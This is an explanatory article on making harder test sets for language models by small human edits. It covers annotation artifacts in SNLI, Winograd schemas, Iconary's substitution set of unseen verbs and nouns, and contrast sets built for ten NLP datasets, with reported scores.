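# Harder test sets made by small human edits: verb and noun substitution, contrast sets and related methods

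## Why edit existing test items instead of collecting new ones?

People make an edited test set by taking existing test questions for a machine-learning model and changing one thing in each, such as a verb, a noun or a condition. The method is used mainly in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to work with text. Researchers developed it because models were scoring very well on ordinary tests but failing on questions that differed from those tests in ways no human reader would find hard.

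An *item* is a test question together with its correct answer. Developers usually gather one large pool of items and split it at random. The model learns from one part, the training set, and then answers the unseen questions in the other, the test set. A good score therefore rules out mere memorisation. But a random split also makes the two parts alike, even in accidental ways. If the collection process leaves a quirk throughout the pool, both parts will have it, and a model can pass the test by relying on that quirk.

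*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) shows this with a toy problem. A small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but drops to random guessing on pictures that break it, because it had learned to go by position. A test that resembles the training data this closely can't show which rule the network learned, since at least three rules would pass it: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels (the moons are smaller).

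The first test in that example is *in-distribution* because its items come from the same source and process as the training data. The second is *out-of-distribution* because its items differ systematically from the training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) formally defines training and in-distribution test items as coming from one distribution, P₀, and out-of-distribution items as coming from a shifted one, P̃, in which some kinds of input are more or less common than in P₀. A rule that works under P₀ without the intended skill is a *shortcut*. Shortcuts also occur well beyond toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector for X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, in one case by a metal token visible on the image, and then relied on how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

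### Sleeping, tv and cat

The best-known case in language is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset of 2015. Each item pairs a photo caption, called the premise, with a second sentence, called the hypothesis. The model must decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). Paid online workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one of each kind.

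Nobody should be able to answer a natural language inference item without reading the premise. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67.0% of the SNLI test items right. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the same kind of classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common answer. A model that is given only part of each item, to test whether that part gives the answer away, is called a *partial-input baseline*.

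The patterns it picked up are *annotation artifacts*, accidental traces of how people wrote the data. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues computed log [p(word, answer) / (p(word) · p(answer))] for every word and every answer. This quantity is high when the two occur together more often than expected by chance. The results suggest that annotators used shortcuts to write items quickly. "Sleeping" contradicts any caption in which somebody is doing something, and "cat" is probably there because many captions are about dogs. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, note that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment items in either the training set or the test set, so a model that treats them as marks of contradiction does better on both. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports a 97.5% link between one such pattern, "dog"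 followed by "sleeping", and a single answer.

Some of the habits may come from the instructions. The worked example in SNLI's guidelines turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment. No single cue accounts for much of the 67%, though. Of the five words most typical of contradiction, the most frequent appeared in only 3.2% of contradiction hypotheses. The 67% comes from many small habits combined, including sentence length, so removing a few words would not clean the data.

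To measure how far the leading models of the time relied on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and items that it got wrong. Three models scored 84.7% to 86.5% on the whole test set, 92.4% to 93.4% on the items the classifier got right, and 69.4% to 72.7% on the others. That is a large gap, but the models were clearly using the premise some of the time, because a model that used only the classifier's cues would have failed nearly all of the items the classifier got wrong.

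The artifacts are still in the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the wording of a hypothesis to predict whether a hypothesis-only model would be confident about it, and was right more than 78% of the time. Giving such items less weight in training lowered the model's accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points, about what one would expect if the standard test can barely distinguish a model that relies on artifacts from one that relies on them less.

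### Three ways to get a harder test

A new test set will reflect the same habits as the old one if the same kind of worker produces it under the same instructions. Gardner and colleagues write that new data "will capture similar biases". Researchers have rebuilt the test sets of well-known image collections using the original procedure, but they did so to check whether years of reuse had tuned the field's models to the original pictures.

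Having language models write the new items may not help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained two types of classifier on only the human-written hypotheses from SNLI. The classifiers scored 64% and 72% on SNLI's own evaluation items, and 82% and 88% on items written by GPT-4. The labels of GPT-4's items were therefore easier to guess without the premise, apparently from much the same cues.

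A second remedy is to hold words out. The developer picks some words, removes every training item that contains them, and tests the model on the removed items. This produces a clean out-of-distribution test, since those words certainly didn't appear when the model was trained on the task. But removing an item also removes its other words from the training set, and a test with hundreds of unfamiliar words needs hundreds of such removals, so the model ends up with a smaller vocabulary than the dataset could have given it. For this reason, Clark, Salvador and colleagues (2021) had annotators edit test phrases in *Iconary*, a dataset built around a drawing-and-guessing game, "to maintain the vocabulary size of our training data". Holding words out also doesn't remove the writers' habits, since an item with a rare noun can still have "nobody" in its hypothesis.

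Deleting the easy items causes a related problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all the contradictions containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailment items, making it a new artifact associated with those labels. Many easy items are also valid and test facts a model should learn, such as that a dog is an animal.

Editing existing items leaves the training set unchanged. Unlike the other remedies, it also allows a comparison between each edited item and its *original item* (some authors call it the pivot), which differs from it in one known respect. If a model answers the original correctly and the edited version wrongly, there are few possible explanations. The edit need not remove the artifacts. Gardner and colleagues want edits small enough to preserve any artifacts in the original while changing the correct answer, so that the old cue now points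 to the wrong answer.

Editing has its own drawbacks. It takes careful human work, and the resulting set covers only the changes its editors thought of. Because the edited items are not a sample from any natural source, a score of 60% on them does not estimate how often the model will be right in use.

### Three kinds of edit

Suppose an inference item has the premise "A boy is washing a dog in the garden" and the hypothesis "An animal is getting wet". The correct answer is entailment. A *minimal edit* changes one thing and preserves as much of the rest as possible, and here are three minimal edits of the premise:

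| Edit | Premise after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original item) | A boy is washing a dog in the garden. | Entailment |
| Changes the answer | A boy is **brushing** a dog in the garden. | Neutral |
| Preserves the answer | A boy is **bathing** a dog in the garden. | Entailment |
| Brings in an unseen word | A boy is washing a **ferret** in the garden. | Entailment |

The last row assumes that "ferret" doesn't appear in the training set for the task, although it may well have appeared in the general text a language model was first trained on. An unseen word can also change the answer, so this kind of edit overlaps with the other two. It has its own row because it tests whether a model can apply what it learned about dogs to an animal that doesn't appear in the task's training set.

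The three edits catch different faults. A model that reads only the hypothesis receives "An animal is getting wet" four times and must give the same answer each time. If that answer is entailment, the model is right on three rows and wrong only on the one with "brushing". No rule that ignores the premise can get both the original and the answer-changing edit right. This model would still pass the answer-preserving edit, sometimes called a *label-preserving edit*. That edit catches the opposite fault, in which a model relies on the exact word "washing" and fails when a near-synonym replaces it.

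### Minimal pairs, Winograd schemas and Build It, Break It

Linguists were making one-change comparisons long before anyone tested a language model. A minimal pair is two words that differ in a single sound and have different meanings, like "pat" and "bat", which show that the difference between p and b carries meaning in English. Gardner and colleagues trace the idea to Kenneth Pike's *Phonemics*, which they date to 1946. Dresher's *The Phoneme* dates it to 1947 and gives its subtitle as *A technique for reducing languages to writing*. The purpose was to help people devise alphabets, since they need to know which differences in sound deserve separate letters.

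Dresher's account of Pitta-Pitta, an Australian language, includes both outcomes of swapping one sound for another. Replacing the first vowel of *marra* ("open") with u produces another word, *murra* ("stick"). But the vowels of English "been" and "bin" are two pronunciations of one vowel in Pitta-Pitta, and the surrounding sounds determine which one a speaker uses, so swapping them does not produce another word. The first swap resembles an edit that changes a test item's answer, and the second resembles an edit that preserves it. Phonology contributed the logic of the comparison, which is to hold everything else fixed, change one element, and see whether the result counts as different.

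Winograd schemas applied this logic to testing machines. The name comes from an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, and Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of such schemas in 2011. In one schema from *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, a trophy "doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the program must say which of the two objects "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase. Every schema must contain a word whose replacement reverses the answer in this way, and the test uses one of the two versions, chosen at random.

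The requirement is meant to stop programs from relying on word order or on which words often appear together, since the two versions are nearly identical in both respects but have opposite answers. Levesque and colleagues also give examples of schemas that fail, either because a shortcut remains or because the answer is ambiguous. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the other word, only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence. "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner" clearly makes Bill the winner, but with "pleased" in place of "jealous" it could be either man. The design worked less well than its inventors hoped. Roughly one schema in seven allowed a guess from word association, and by 2019 a language model was answering about 90% correctly.

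Experts wrote Winograd schemas from scratch. The step to editing items from an existing dataset is clearest in "Build It, Break It", a competition that Ettinger, Rao and colleagues organised and described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017). "Builders" submitted systems that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. "Breakers" looked at the systems' output on sample data, then took sentences from a pool that the organisers supplied and made a targeted change to each. They could change the correct answer or keep it, and the organisers encouraged them to write down their reasons. An answer-preserving edit might turn "I love this movie!" into "I'm mad for this movie!", in the hope that a crude system would misclassify the sentence because of "mad". One answer-changing edit replaced "unnerving" with "hilarious" in a remark about an actor's humourless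 intensity.

A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. Each of the six systems tested broke on 24% to 29% of the pairs. These figures understate how often the systems failed, because a pair did not count if a system got both sentences wrong. One edit, from "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", broke all six. Because the edit was so small, Ettinger and colleagues could say that none of the systems correctly handled the effect of "just … enough" on an otherwise negative sentence. When a breaker had reordered half the sentence, they could not tell what had caused the failure.

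The organisers also found some of the breakers' answers questionable and some of the edits much larger than they had intended. For later rounds, they recommended an outside check on disputed answers and a concrete definition of a minimal pair.

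## How were annotators told to swap verbs and nouns in Iconary?

For the Iconary dataset, Clark and colleagues gave annotators two fixed instructions and two lists of words to choose from, whereas Build It, Break It let its breakers decide how small a change should be. Clark and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that had learned a drawing-and-guessing game could still play it when the phrase contained a verb or noun that had never appeared in its training games.

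### The game

Iconary is a cooperative game for two players, based on Pictionary. The Drawer sees a short phrase and arranges ready-made icons to convey it. The Guesser tries to guess the phrase from the drawing. If the guesses are wrong, the Drawer can revise the drawing and the Guesser can try again. Either player can be a person or a program.

The supply of icons is limited, so Drawers must improvise. AllenAI's *About Iconary*, a page about an earlier public version of the game, describes a person drawing "reading in the library". The player suggested the library with icons of men, women, a book and a newspaper, and used an abstract symbol for reading. In another game, the program was drawing and its human partner had two words of the phrase wrong. The program emphasized related icons more, such as an ambulance, and the partner then guessed "hospital".

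In Iconary the phrase is the correct answer, so changing it produces a new answer with no drawing to go with it. Two people then have to play the game before there is any input for a Guesser program. An edited language inference item, by contrast, is ready to use once somebody has checked its label.

### Why edit, with only 250 verbs?

Clark and colleagues took their roughly 41,000 original phrases from summaries of pictures in imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity, who is doing it and often what they are doing it to and where. The phrases contain 250 different verbs.

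Holding out 50 of the original dataset's verbs for testing would have removed an average of about 8,200 phrases from training. Editing phrases instead let the team offer annotators 660 new verbs, more than twice as many as the original dataset contained.

The annotators edited phrases from the in-distribution test set. This was a sensible choice, because a model might have memorised a training phrase and could then recall everything except the new word. A test phrase does not appear as a whole in the training data, although most of its words do.

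### The lists and the two instructions

The replacement words came from two lists, one of 660 verbs and one of about 4,600 nouns. The words had to be absent from the training data and possible to draw, so the team filtered the lists by hand. Otherwise, a low score could have reflected words that nobody can draw with icons, such as "nuance", rather than a weakness in the model. Because of this filter, the test covers mainly words for visible things and actions, and a model's score doesn't show how it would handle abstract words.

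Annotators received a phrase together with one of two instructions:

- **New verb:** write a phrase that uses a verb from the list and keeps at least one noun from the original.
- **New noun:** write a phrase that keeps the original verb and uses a noun from the list.

In both cases, annotators were told to keep as much of the rest of the phrase as they could. The table shows the instructions applied to an invented phrase, assuming that "blindfolding", "stapling" and "llama" are on the lists.

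| Instruction | Resulting phrase | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| None (original item) | farmer feeding a horse in a barn | |
| New verb | farmer **blindfolding** a horse in a barn | All three nouns |
| New verb, with a less convenient word | farmer **stapling** a **poster** in a barn | Two nouns |
| New noun | farmer feeding a **llama** in a barn | The verb and two nouns |

The third row shows why the verb instruction requires only one of the original nouns to stay. A verb limits which nouns make sense with it, and "stapling" doesn't make sense with "horse". If annotators had to keep every noun, they would have had to reject many verbs on the list or write nonsense. But because some edits change more than one word, a Guesser that fails on the stapling phrase might have failed because of "stapling" or because of "poster". The noun instruction is stricter, since most nouns can be replaced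 without changing any other words. For example, "feeding" works as well with "llama" as with "horse".

These phrases can be called a *substitution set*, meaning test items made by replacing a verb or noun with a word from a prepared list. Iconary annotators only had to use an unfamiliar word in a phrase that still made sense, without thinking about how a model reaches its answers. Editors of a contrast set have a different goal, which is to find a small change that reverses the answer to a question.

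### Suggesting words

Finding a suitable replacement among 4,600 nouns takes a while, so Clark and colleagues built a recommender that suggested words related to the phrase. It used fastText, which represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. fastText learns these vectors from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. For "horse", a recommender of this kind would probably rank "llama" well above "stapler".

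The suggestions saved time and probably made the phrases more coherent, but they may also have made them more predictable. An annotator in a hurry will tend to accept one of the first few suggestions, which are the words that most often appear in sentences like the original. Language models learn from the same regularity. If a Guesser program can narrow the answer down to "some animal that farmers feed", "llama" is among the better guesses, whereas a replacement picked at random from the list would be much harder to predict. The edited phrases may therefore be easier for such models than the size of the word lists suggests.

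### How many phrases?

The paper gives three different counts of the edited phrases: 2,800 in the main text, 3,000 (1,500 plus 1,500) in an appendix, and 3,100 (800 plus 2,300) in a table of the dataset's contents. Rounding to the nearest hundred could explain the difference between the appendix and the table, but not the lower count in the main text. The discrepancy is too small to affect any of the results below.

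With around 3,000 phrases and more than 5,000 listed words, most words can have appeared only once or twice, if at all. That is too few to tell whether a model understands any particular unseen word, though the set can still be used to measure how well it handles unseen words in general.

Clark and colleagues divided the edited phrases into a development set, for trying out design choices, and a test set, for the final scores. Developers could therefore try a model on phrases with unseen words before the final test, and the team did so. Their own Guesser has features designed to help with unseen words. Its scores measure how well a model can do when its developers know what kind of change to expect, which is easier than meeting the change for the first time after release.

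### Results from 2021

Clark and colleagues built the main Guesser program, TGuesser, from T5, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of general text. They trained it further on Iconary games from their collection of more than 55,000 between human players. T5 handles only text, so TGuesser received each drawing as a written description of its icons.

A model trained this way becomes less likely to guess words that never occurred in the training games, even if it learned them from general text. The team's adaptations for unseen words were meant to correct this. One of them, rare-word boosting, raises the scores of rare words as the model generates a guess.

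The team compared TGuesser to a version without these adaptations and to a Transformer (the type of neural network T5 uses) trained only on Iconary games. They scored the programs automatically by running them on recorded games between two people.

| Guesser | Measure | Original test phrases | Edited phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Win rate in games between two people | 76.8% | 54.1% |
| TGuesser | Automatic win score | 84.3 | 37.4 |
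| TGuesser without the adaptations | Automatic win score | 85.9 | 22.7 |
| Transformer without pretraining | Automatic win score | 79.9 | 0.0 |

On the original phrases, the three programs score within six points of each other, the version of TGuesser without the adaptations does best, and pretraining seems to help little. On the edited phrases, the scores spread over 37 points and the full TGuesser comes first. This is the best argument for the substitution set, because the ordinary test ranked the two versions of TGuesser in the wrong order for anyone who cares about new words.

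The score of zero makes sense for a model that learned its words only from the training games, because every edited phrase contains a word missing from those games, such as "llama", and winning requires the whole phrase. The unadapted version's score of 22.7 roughly measures what T5's earlier training on general text contributed, although the two programs may differ in other ways too. The adaptations added another 14.7 points without teaching the model any new words, so the unadapted version must have failed partly because it tended not to use words it already knew.

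T5's pretraining text almost certainly included information about llamas, so the edited phrases tested whether the program could use that knowledge in a game that had never required it before.

### Live games

Recorded games are an awkward test for a Guesser program because the Drawer revised the picture in response to someone else's guesses, and those revisions may not address the program's mistakes. Clark and colleagues therefore also had people play directly with their programs, on 300 phrases with unseen words.

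TGuesser won 62.9% of these games with a human Drawer, while average human players won 53.8% and elite players won 67.5%. TGuesser did much better than expected from its automatic score of 37.4, probably in part because the Drawers could see where it was going wrong and redraw.

If each percentage comes from one game for each of the 300 phrases, the difference between any two percentages has a margin of error of about eight points either way. TGuesser's 9.1-point lead over average players is just outside that margin, and its 4.6-point deficit against elite players is well inside it. TGuesser was probably a better Guesser than the average player, but the sample is too small to tell whether elite players were better than TGuesser.

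The drawing program, TDrawer, won only 41.7% of its games with human Guessers. That is 12 points below average human players and nearly 26 below elite ones, a difference too large to put down to chance. This may be partly because TDrawer used a smaller version of T5 than TGuesser did.

In the error analysis, TDrawer sometimes left unseen verbs out of its drawings. Given the invented phrase about blindfolding, a program with this fault would draw a farmer, a horse and a barn, but nothing to represent the blindfold. A human partner couldn't tell from the drawing whether the phrase was about blindfolding or feeding, and redrawing wouldn't help unless the program tried to draw the missing verb.

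This fault also suggests why unseen words hurt the Drawer more than the Guesser. A Guesser can use knowledge from general text about which words go together to get from a farmer, a horse and a strip of cloth to "blindfolding". A Drawer has to invent a combination of icons for the word. General text provides much less direct help with that, and nobody drew that verb in the training games.

### What the drop can be blamed on

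People also scored nearly 23 points lower on the edited phrases. They weren't trained on the earlier games as the programs were, so words missing from those games can't explain their difficulty. Some of the new words are rarer in ordinary life, which makes them harder to draw and to think of. Part of the drop in the programs' scores must have the same cause, so not all of TGuesser's 47-point drop reflects a failure to generalise.

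The edited phrases also describe scenes that annotators imagined, whereas the original phrases summarise photographs. Farmers feed horses every day but rarely blindfold them, so an edited phrase may be harder to guess because its scene is odd, even if its words are familiar. Asking annotators to make the same kind of edit with familiar words would have helped separate the effect of odd scenes from that of unseen words. A large drop on those phrases would have suggested that the odd scenes caused the difficulty, and a small drop would have suggested that the unseen words did.

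Some recent evidence suggests that odd scenes can be very hard for models even when the words are familiar. 虎嗅网's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports a contest in which nine models drew pictures by writing code and then guessed what the pictures showed. GPT-6 Astra came first with 75.5 points, barely ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1. Scores on ordinary words ranged from 70 to 87, but no model scored above 34 on scenes that contradicted common sense. Most guesses for "mouse chases cat" were wrong, although every word in it is common, and no model recognised a cat cleaning up a person's droppings. When a picture was unclear, the models guessed the usual version of the scene. If Iconary's recommender steered annotators towards usual replacements, it steered them away from scenes that are still hard for these much stronger models.

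Clark and colleagues drew their human players from more than one pool, which complicates the comparison further because the players behind one percentage may have been more skilled or practised than those behind another. The gap between average and elite players on the same kind of phrase is 13.7 points, larger than the gap between TGuesser and the average player. The choice of players could therefore affect a score as much as what the dataset was meant to measure.

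Comparing each edited phrase with its original would remove some of these doubts, but a clean comparison isn't possible because the two phrases were drawn in separate games. If a program guesses "farmer feeding a horse in a barn" but misses "farmer feeding a llama in a barn", the second Drawer may have arranged the barn differently or drawn the llama badly. Clark and colleagues therefore compared average scores for the two groups of phrases instead of scoring them in pairs. The small edits kept the topics and sentence patterns of the two groups similar, which makes the averages more comparable.

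The annotators chose words that were absent from the training data, without selecting for phrases that a particular model gets wrong, so the edited phrases are not adversarial in the strict sense. Some are probably easy as a result. If the icon library contains a llama, for example, a program that reads icon descriptions may be able to copy the new noun into its guess. But the test does not target any one model's weaknesses, so a comparison between TGuesser and a later program would not be biased against either from the start.

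### Has anyone tried newer models?

No recent model seems to have a published score on Iconary's edited phrases. Researchers still cite the dataset, as *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) does in a study of visual communication, but those who build drawing games have generally collected new material. For *Sketchtopia*, Khan and Sarvadevabhatla (2025) recorded about 20,000 sessions in which people sketched freehand and could respond to each other with simple feedback symbols. This gives players more ways to communicate than Iconary does, but Sketchtopia's target words come from a pool of 200, a far narrower vocabulary than Iconary's, and the dataset isn't designed to test unseen words.

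*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human players with models. One model describes a target picture, a second generates an image from the description, and the first then asks for corrections. Such a game can use new targets without recruiting players, which would remove the largest expense of Iconary's edited phrases. But it is harder to score, because someone has to judge how closely two pictures resemble each other, while an Iconary guess only has to be checked against the phrase. When Hakimov and colleagues asked people and models which of two images was closer to the target, even the best automated judge reached only slight to fair agreement with the people.

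Running a current model as a Guesser on Iconary's recorded games would be comparatively easy, since the drawings already exist, but the results would need careful interpretation. The team released the complete games with their answers, because the scoring needs both, and asked researchers to look at the test sets as little as possible. A model trained on web data since 2021 may still have seen the phrases. The replacement words also would not necessarily be new to a current model in the way they were to TGuesser. The lists contain words missing from Iconary's training games, but there is no reason to expect "llama" to be less familiar than "horse" to a general-purpose model that has never trained on those games.

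## What is a contrast set, and how is one made?

A *contrast set* is a test item grouped with slightly edited versions of it, which usually have a different correct answer. Unlike Iconary's substitution sets, it can use entirely ordinary words. Gardner and 25 colleagues proposed the method in 2020 and built contrast sets for ten existing datasets.

### Gaps in the data

Every possible test item can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper, colored red or blue according to its correct answer. The true border between red and blue winds back and forth, so a model has to learn a complicated rule to follow it. But the people who write a dataset have habits that leave parts of the sheet empty. If the border winds mostly through the empty parts, a straight line may separate all the remaining points. A model can then learn the straight line and still pass the test, because the test points come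 from the same parts of the sheet as the training points.

SNLI has almost no entailment items containing "sleeping". An editor can make one from an existing item. The premise "A man is reading on a bench" contradicts the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", but changing "reading" to "napping" makes the hypothesis true. A model that treats "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction gets the original item right and the edited one wrong.

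Nobody can list everything a dataset leaves out, so filling every gap is impossible. Gardner and colleagues instead choose individual test items and add new ones close to each, including some on the other side of the true boundary between labels. This shows whether the model has put the boundary in the right place near those items, but not elsewhere.

### The definitions

Let x be the original item's input, x′ another input and y′ the correct answer to x′. Let d(x, x′) be some measure of the distance between the two inputs, and ε a small number. The *local decision boundary* around x is then the set of all nearby inputs with their correct answers:

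{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

The boundary is defined by the labelled items on either side of it, although the word would normally mean the border itself. This definition avoids the difficulty that text doesn't vary continuously. For example, there is no sentence halfway between one that says "twice" and one that says "three times".

A contrast set, C(x), is any sample from the local decision boundary. Its members usually have a different correct answer from the original, but the definition doesn't require this. In MATRES, one of the ten datasets, the task is to decide which of two events in a news sentence happened first. In one original, a colonel followed a normal progression "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Moving that clause to the front of the sentence doesn't change the order of events, but replacing "once" with "before" reverses it. Both edited versions can belong to the same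 contrast set.

A model f is consistent on a contrast set if f(x′) = y′ for every member. *Contrast consistency* is the share of contrast sets on which the model is consistent. Gardner and colleagues count the original as a member when they calculate it. If an original has three edits and a model answers three of the four items correctly, its accuracy on the set is 75%, but the set counts as inconsistent.

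Adding another example to a contrast set can only lower the consistency score or leave it unchanged. The score on a few edits is therefore an upper bound on how often the model would get every example in the neighbourhood right.

### Why experts stand in for the distance function

The definition needs a distance d, but there isn't a good one for text. Counting changed letters would put "film" far from "movie", though the swap rarely matters, and "possible" close to "impossible". More sophisticated measures exist, but knowing the distance isn't enough to determine whether the edited question still makes sense or what its correct answer is.

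Gardner and colleagues therefore rely on people who know the dataset, preferably those who created it. An expert reads the original and writes something similar but with a different meaning. The expert's judgment replaces both the distance function and the procedure for drawing a sample, and no one sets a value for ε.

This makes the method practical but somewhat less precise. Two experts could write quite different contrast sets for the same item, and "small" has no fixed meaning across datasets. The parsing edits change one noun phrase, while the edits to IMDb film reviews often change several phrases, because a review with praise in four places needs four changes to become negative. If a model fails after several changes, it is harder to tell which one caused the failure.

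### The steps

Making a contrast set begins with listing the phenomena the dataset is meant to test. For a dataset about the order of events, the list might include verb tense, words such as "before" and "once", and the order in which a sentence mentions the events. This was hard to do for BoolQ because its yes-or-no questions come from real Google searches, which people don't write to test a particular linguistic skill, so its editors used a varied mixture of changes.

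The editors next sample originals from the test set and edit them according to the list, without looking at any model's answers. Someone then works out the correct answer to each edited item, which isn't always the opposite of the original answer. For PERSPECTRUM, a dataset of arguments for and against debatable claims, one person reversed the claim, changing "Should we live in space?" to "Should we drop the ambition to live in space?", for example. Two other people then judged whether the accompanying argument supported the new claim. BoolQ had one editor and a separate checker.

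Gardner and colleagues also advise editors to record the type of each edit as they make it, so that they can later sort a model's errors by edit type without guessing at the causes. The finished sets are not used for training, because a model could learn shortcuts specific to the edits.

Ideally, a dataset's creators make its contrast set before releasing the dataset. They then have to say what would convince them that a model has the intended skill before published results influence their view of what is hard. None of the ten datasets met this ideal, because all were already in use.

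### DROP: reading and arithmetic

DROP contains questions about paragraphs on American football games, census results and wars. Answering them is supposed to require counting, sorting or arithmetic over several facts. But the crowd workers who wrote the questions also had habits. The most common answer to "How many...?" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the paragraph.

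The editors made three kinds of change:

- **Added reasoning steps.** Many football questions already needed several steps, such as finding two touchdowns and subtracting their lengths. The editors extended questions about other topics in similar ways.
- **Inverted meaning.** "Shortest" became "longest", or "How many countries" became "Which countries".
- **Reordered events.** Many questions about wars ask which of two events came first. The editors changed the order of the events in the question, their order in the passage, or their dates.

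Swapping the dates changes the answer. If only the order in which the question names the two events is swapped, the answer stays the same, but a model that always picks the event named first will get one of the two versions wrong.

The model tested was MTMSN, a system for DROP built on the 2018 language model BERT. Its score fell from 79.9 on the original test set to 54.2 on the edited items. In a sample of 100 edits, it scored 67.5 on questions with added steps, 53.2 on inverted ones and 47.3 on reordered ones. Extra steps make a question harder for anybody, while a reader hardly notices which of two events a question names first, yet the model did worst on the reordered questions. One would expect this from a model that relied on the order of the paragraph. But the sample contained only 25 reordered questions, so the 20-point gap between reordering and added steps could still be due to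 chance.

### NLVR2: editing the sentence or the picture

In NLVR2, a model is given two photographs and a sentence, and must classify the sentence as true or false. One original sentence says that two chow dogs of similar colour, in similar poses, are face to face in one of the images. This is true of the photographs, but becomes false if the editor changes the sentence to describe two cats, three dogs, or two dogs of different colours.

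Other edits changed quantifiers, such as "at least one" to "exactly one". Whether this changes the answer depends on the photographs. If they show one dog, both versions are true, but if they show two, only "at least one" is true. The editor has to look at the photographs to determine the new answer, and a model should have to as well.

The editors could also keep the sentence and replace a photograph with a freely licensed one from the web. Suppose the sentence says there are more dogs on the left than on the right, and the pictures show two dogs on the left and one on the right. Replacing the right-hand picture with a picture of two dogs makes the sentence false. A model that uses only the sentence must then get one of the two items wrong, just as a hypothesis-only model does when an editor changes the premise.

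LXMERT, a model that takes both text and images, scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items. It answered every item correctly in only 30.1% of the contrast sets, although each item has only two possible answers.

### Parsing: one noun phrase moves the attachment

A dependency parser identifies which other word each word in a sentence depends on. Prepositional phrases are a classic difficulty for parsers because the grammar often allows two readings and only the meaning shows which is right. In "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", the phrase "with meatballs" modifies "spaghetti", but in "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" modifies "ate".

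The editors searched collections of hand-parsed English for sentences of this type and changed a noun phrase next to the preposition. For example, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency". In the first sentence, the "with" phrase attaches to "talks", because the commanders are the people to talk to. In the second, it attaches to "demanded", because the urgency describes the demanding. Only the words after "with" change, so a parser must take account of them to get both sentences right.

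There were 150 such pairs, half going from verb to noun and half from noun to verb. The parser attached the phrase correctly in 97 of the original sentences (64.7%) and 69 of the edited ones (46.0%). It got both sentences right in 26 pairs (17.3%), so it got exactly one right in 114.

Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser had a fixed attachment preference for each combination of words. Given "demanded talks with", it attached the phrase to whichever of "demanded" and "talks" usually goes with "with", regardless of what came next. The 114 half-right pairs fit this explanation well, and even choosing between the two attachments at random would get about a quarter of the pairs completely right. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard English benchmark, where most attachments aren't ambiguous and a fault like this barely affects the score.

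However, the original sentences were harder than usual for the parser. Its accuracy was 64.7% on these, compared with about 79% for prepositions in general. The 17.3% therefore measures how well it handled a difficult construction, not the share of ordinary sentences it could parse.

### The ten datasets

AllenNLP's *What are Contrast Sets?*, the page where the team released the data, sorts the ten datasets into five for reading comprehension, four for classification and one for parsing. The scores below are for models from 2020 or shortly before, most of them built on BERT or closely related models, and are of historical interest only.

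| Dataset | What the model has to do | Edited items | Original score | Contrast score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Count, sort and calculate from a passage | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO | Judge how long or how often things happen | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
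| ROPES | Apply a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| IMDb | Classify film reviews as positive or negative | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Put two events in order | 401 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence about two photographs | 994 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
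| English parsing | Attach a prepositional phrase | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Every score fell, by between 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM and 25.7 on DROP. These falls are not a sound basis for ranking the datasets, which differ in the models used, the scoring rules and the size of the edits. DROP and Quoref give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, while ROPES and MC-TACO count only exact matches. The number of edits per set also varies, from one for IMDb to an average of nearly five for BoolQ, and a model has more chances to fail a larger set.

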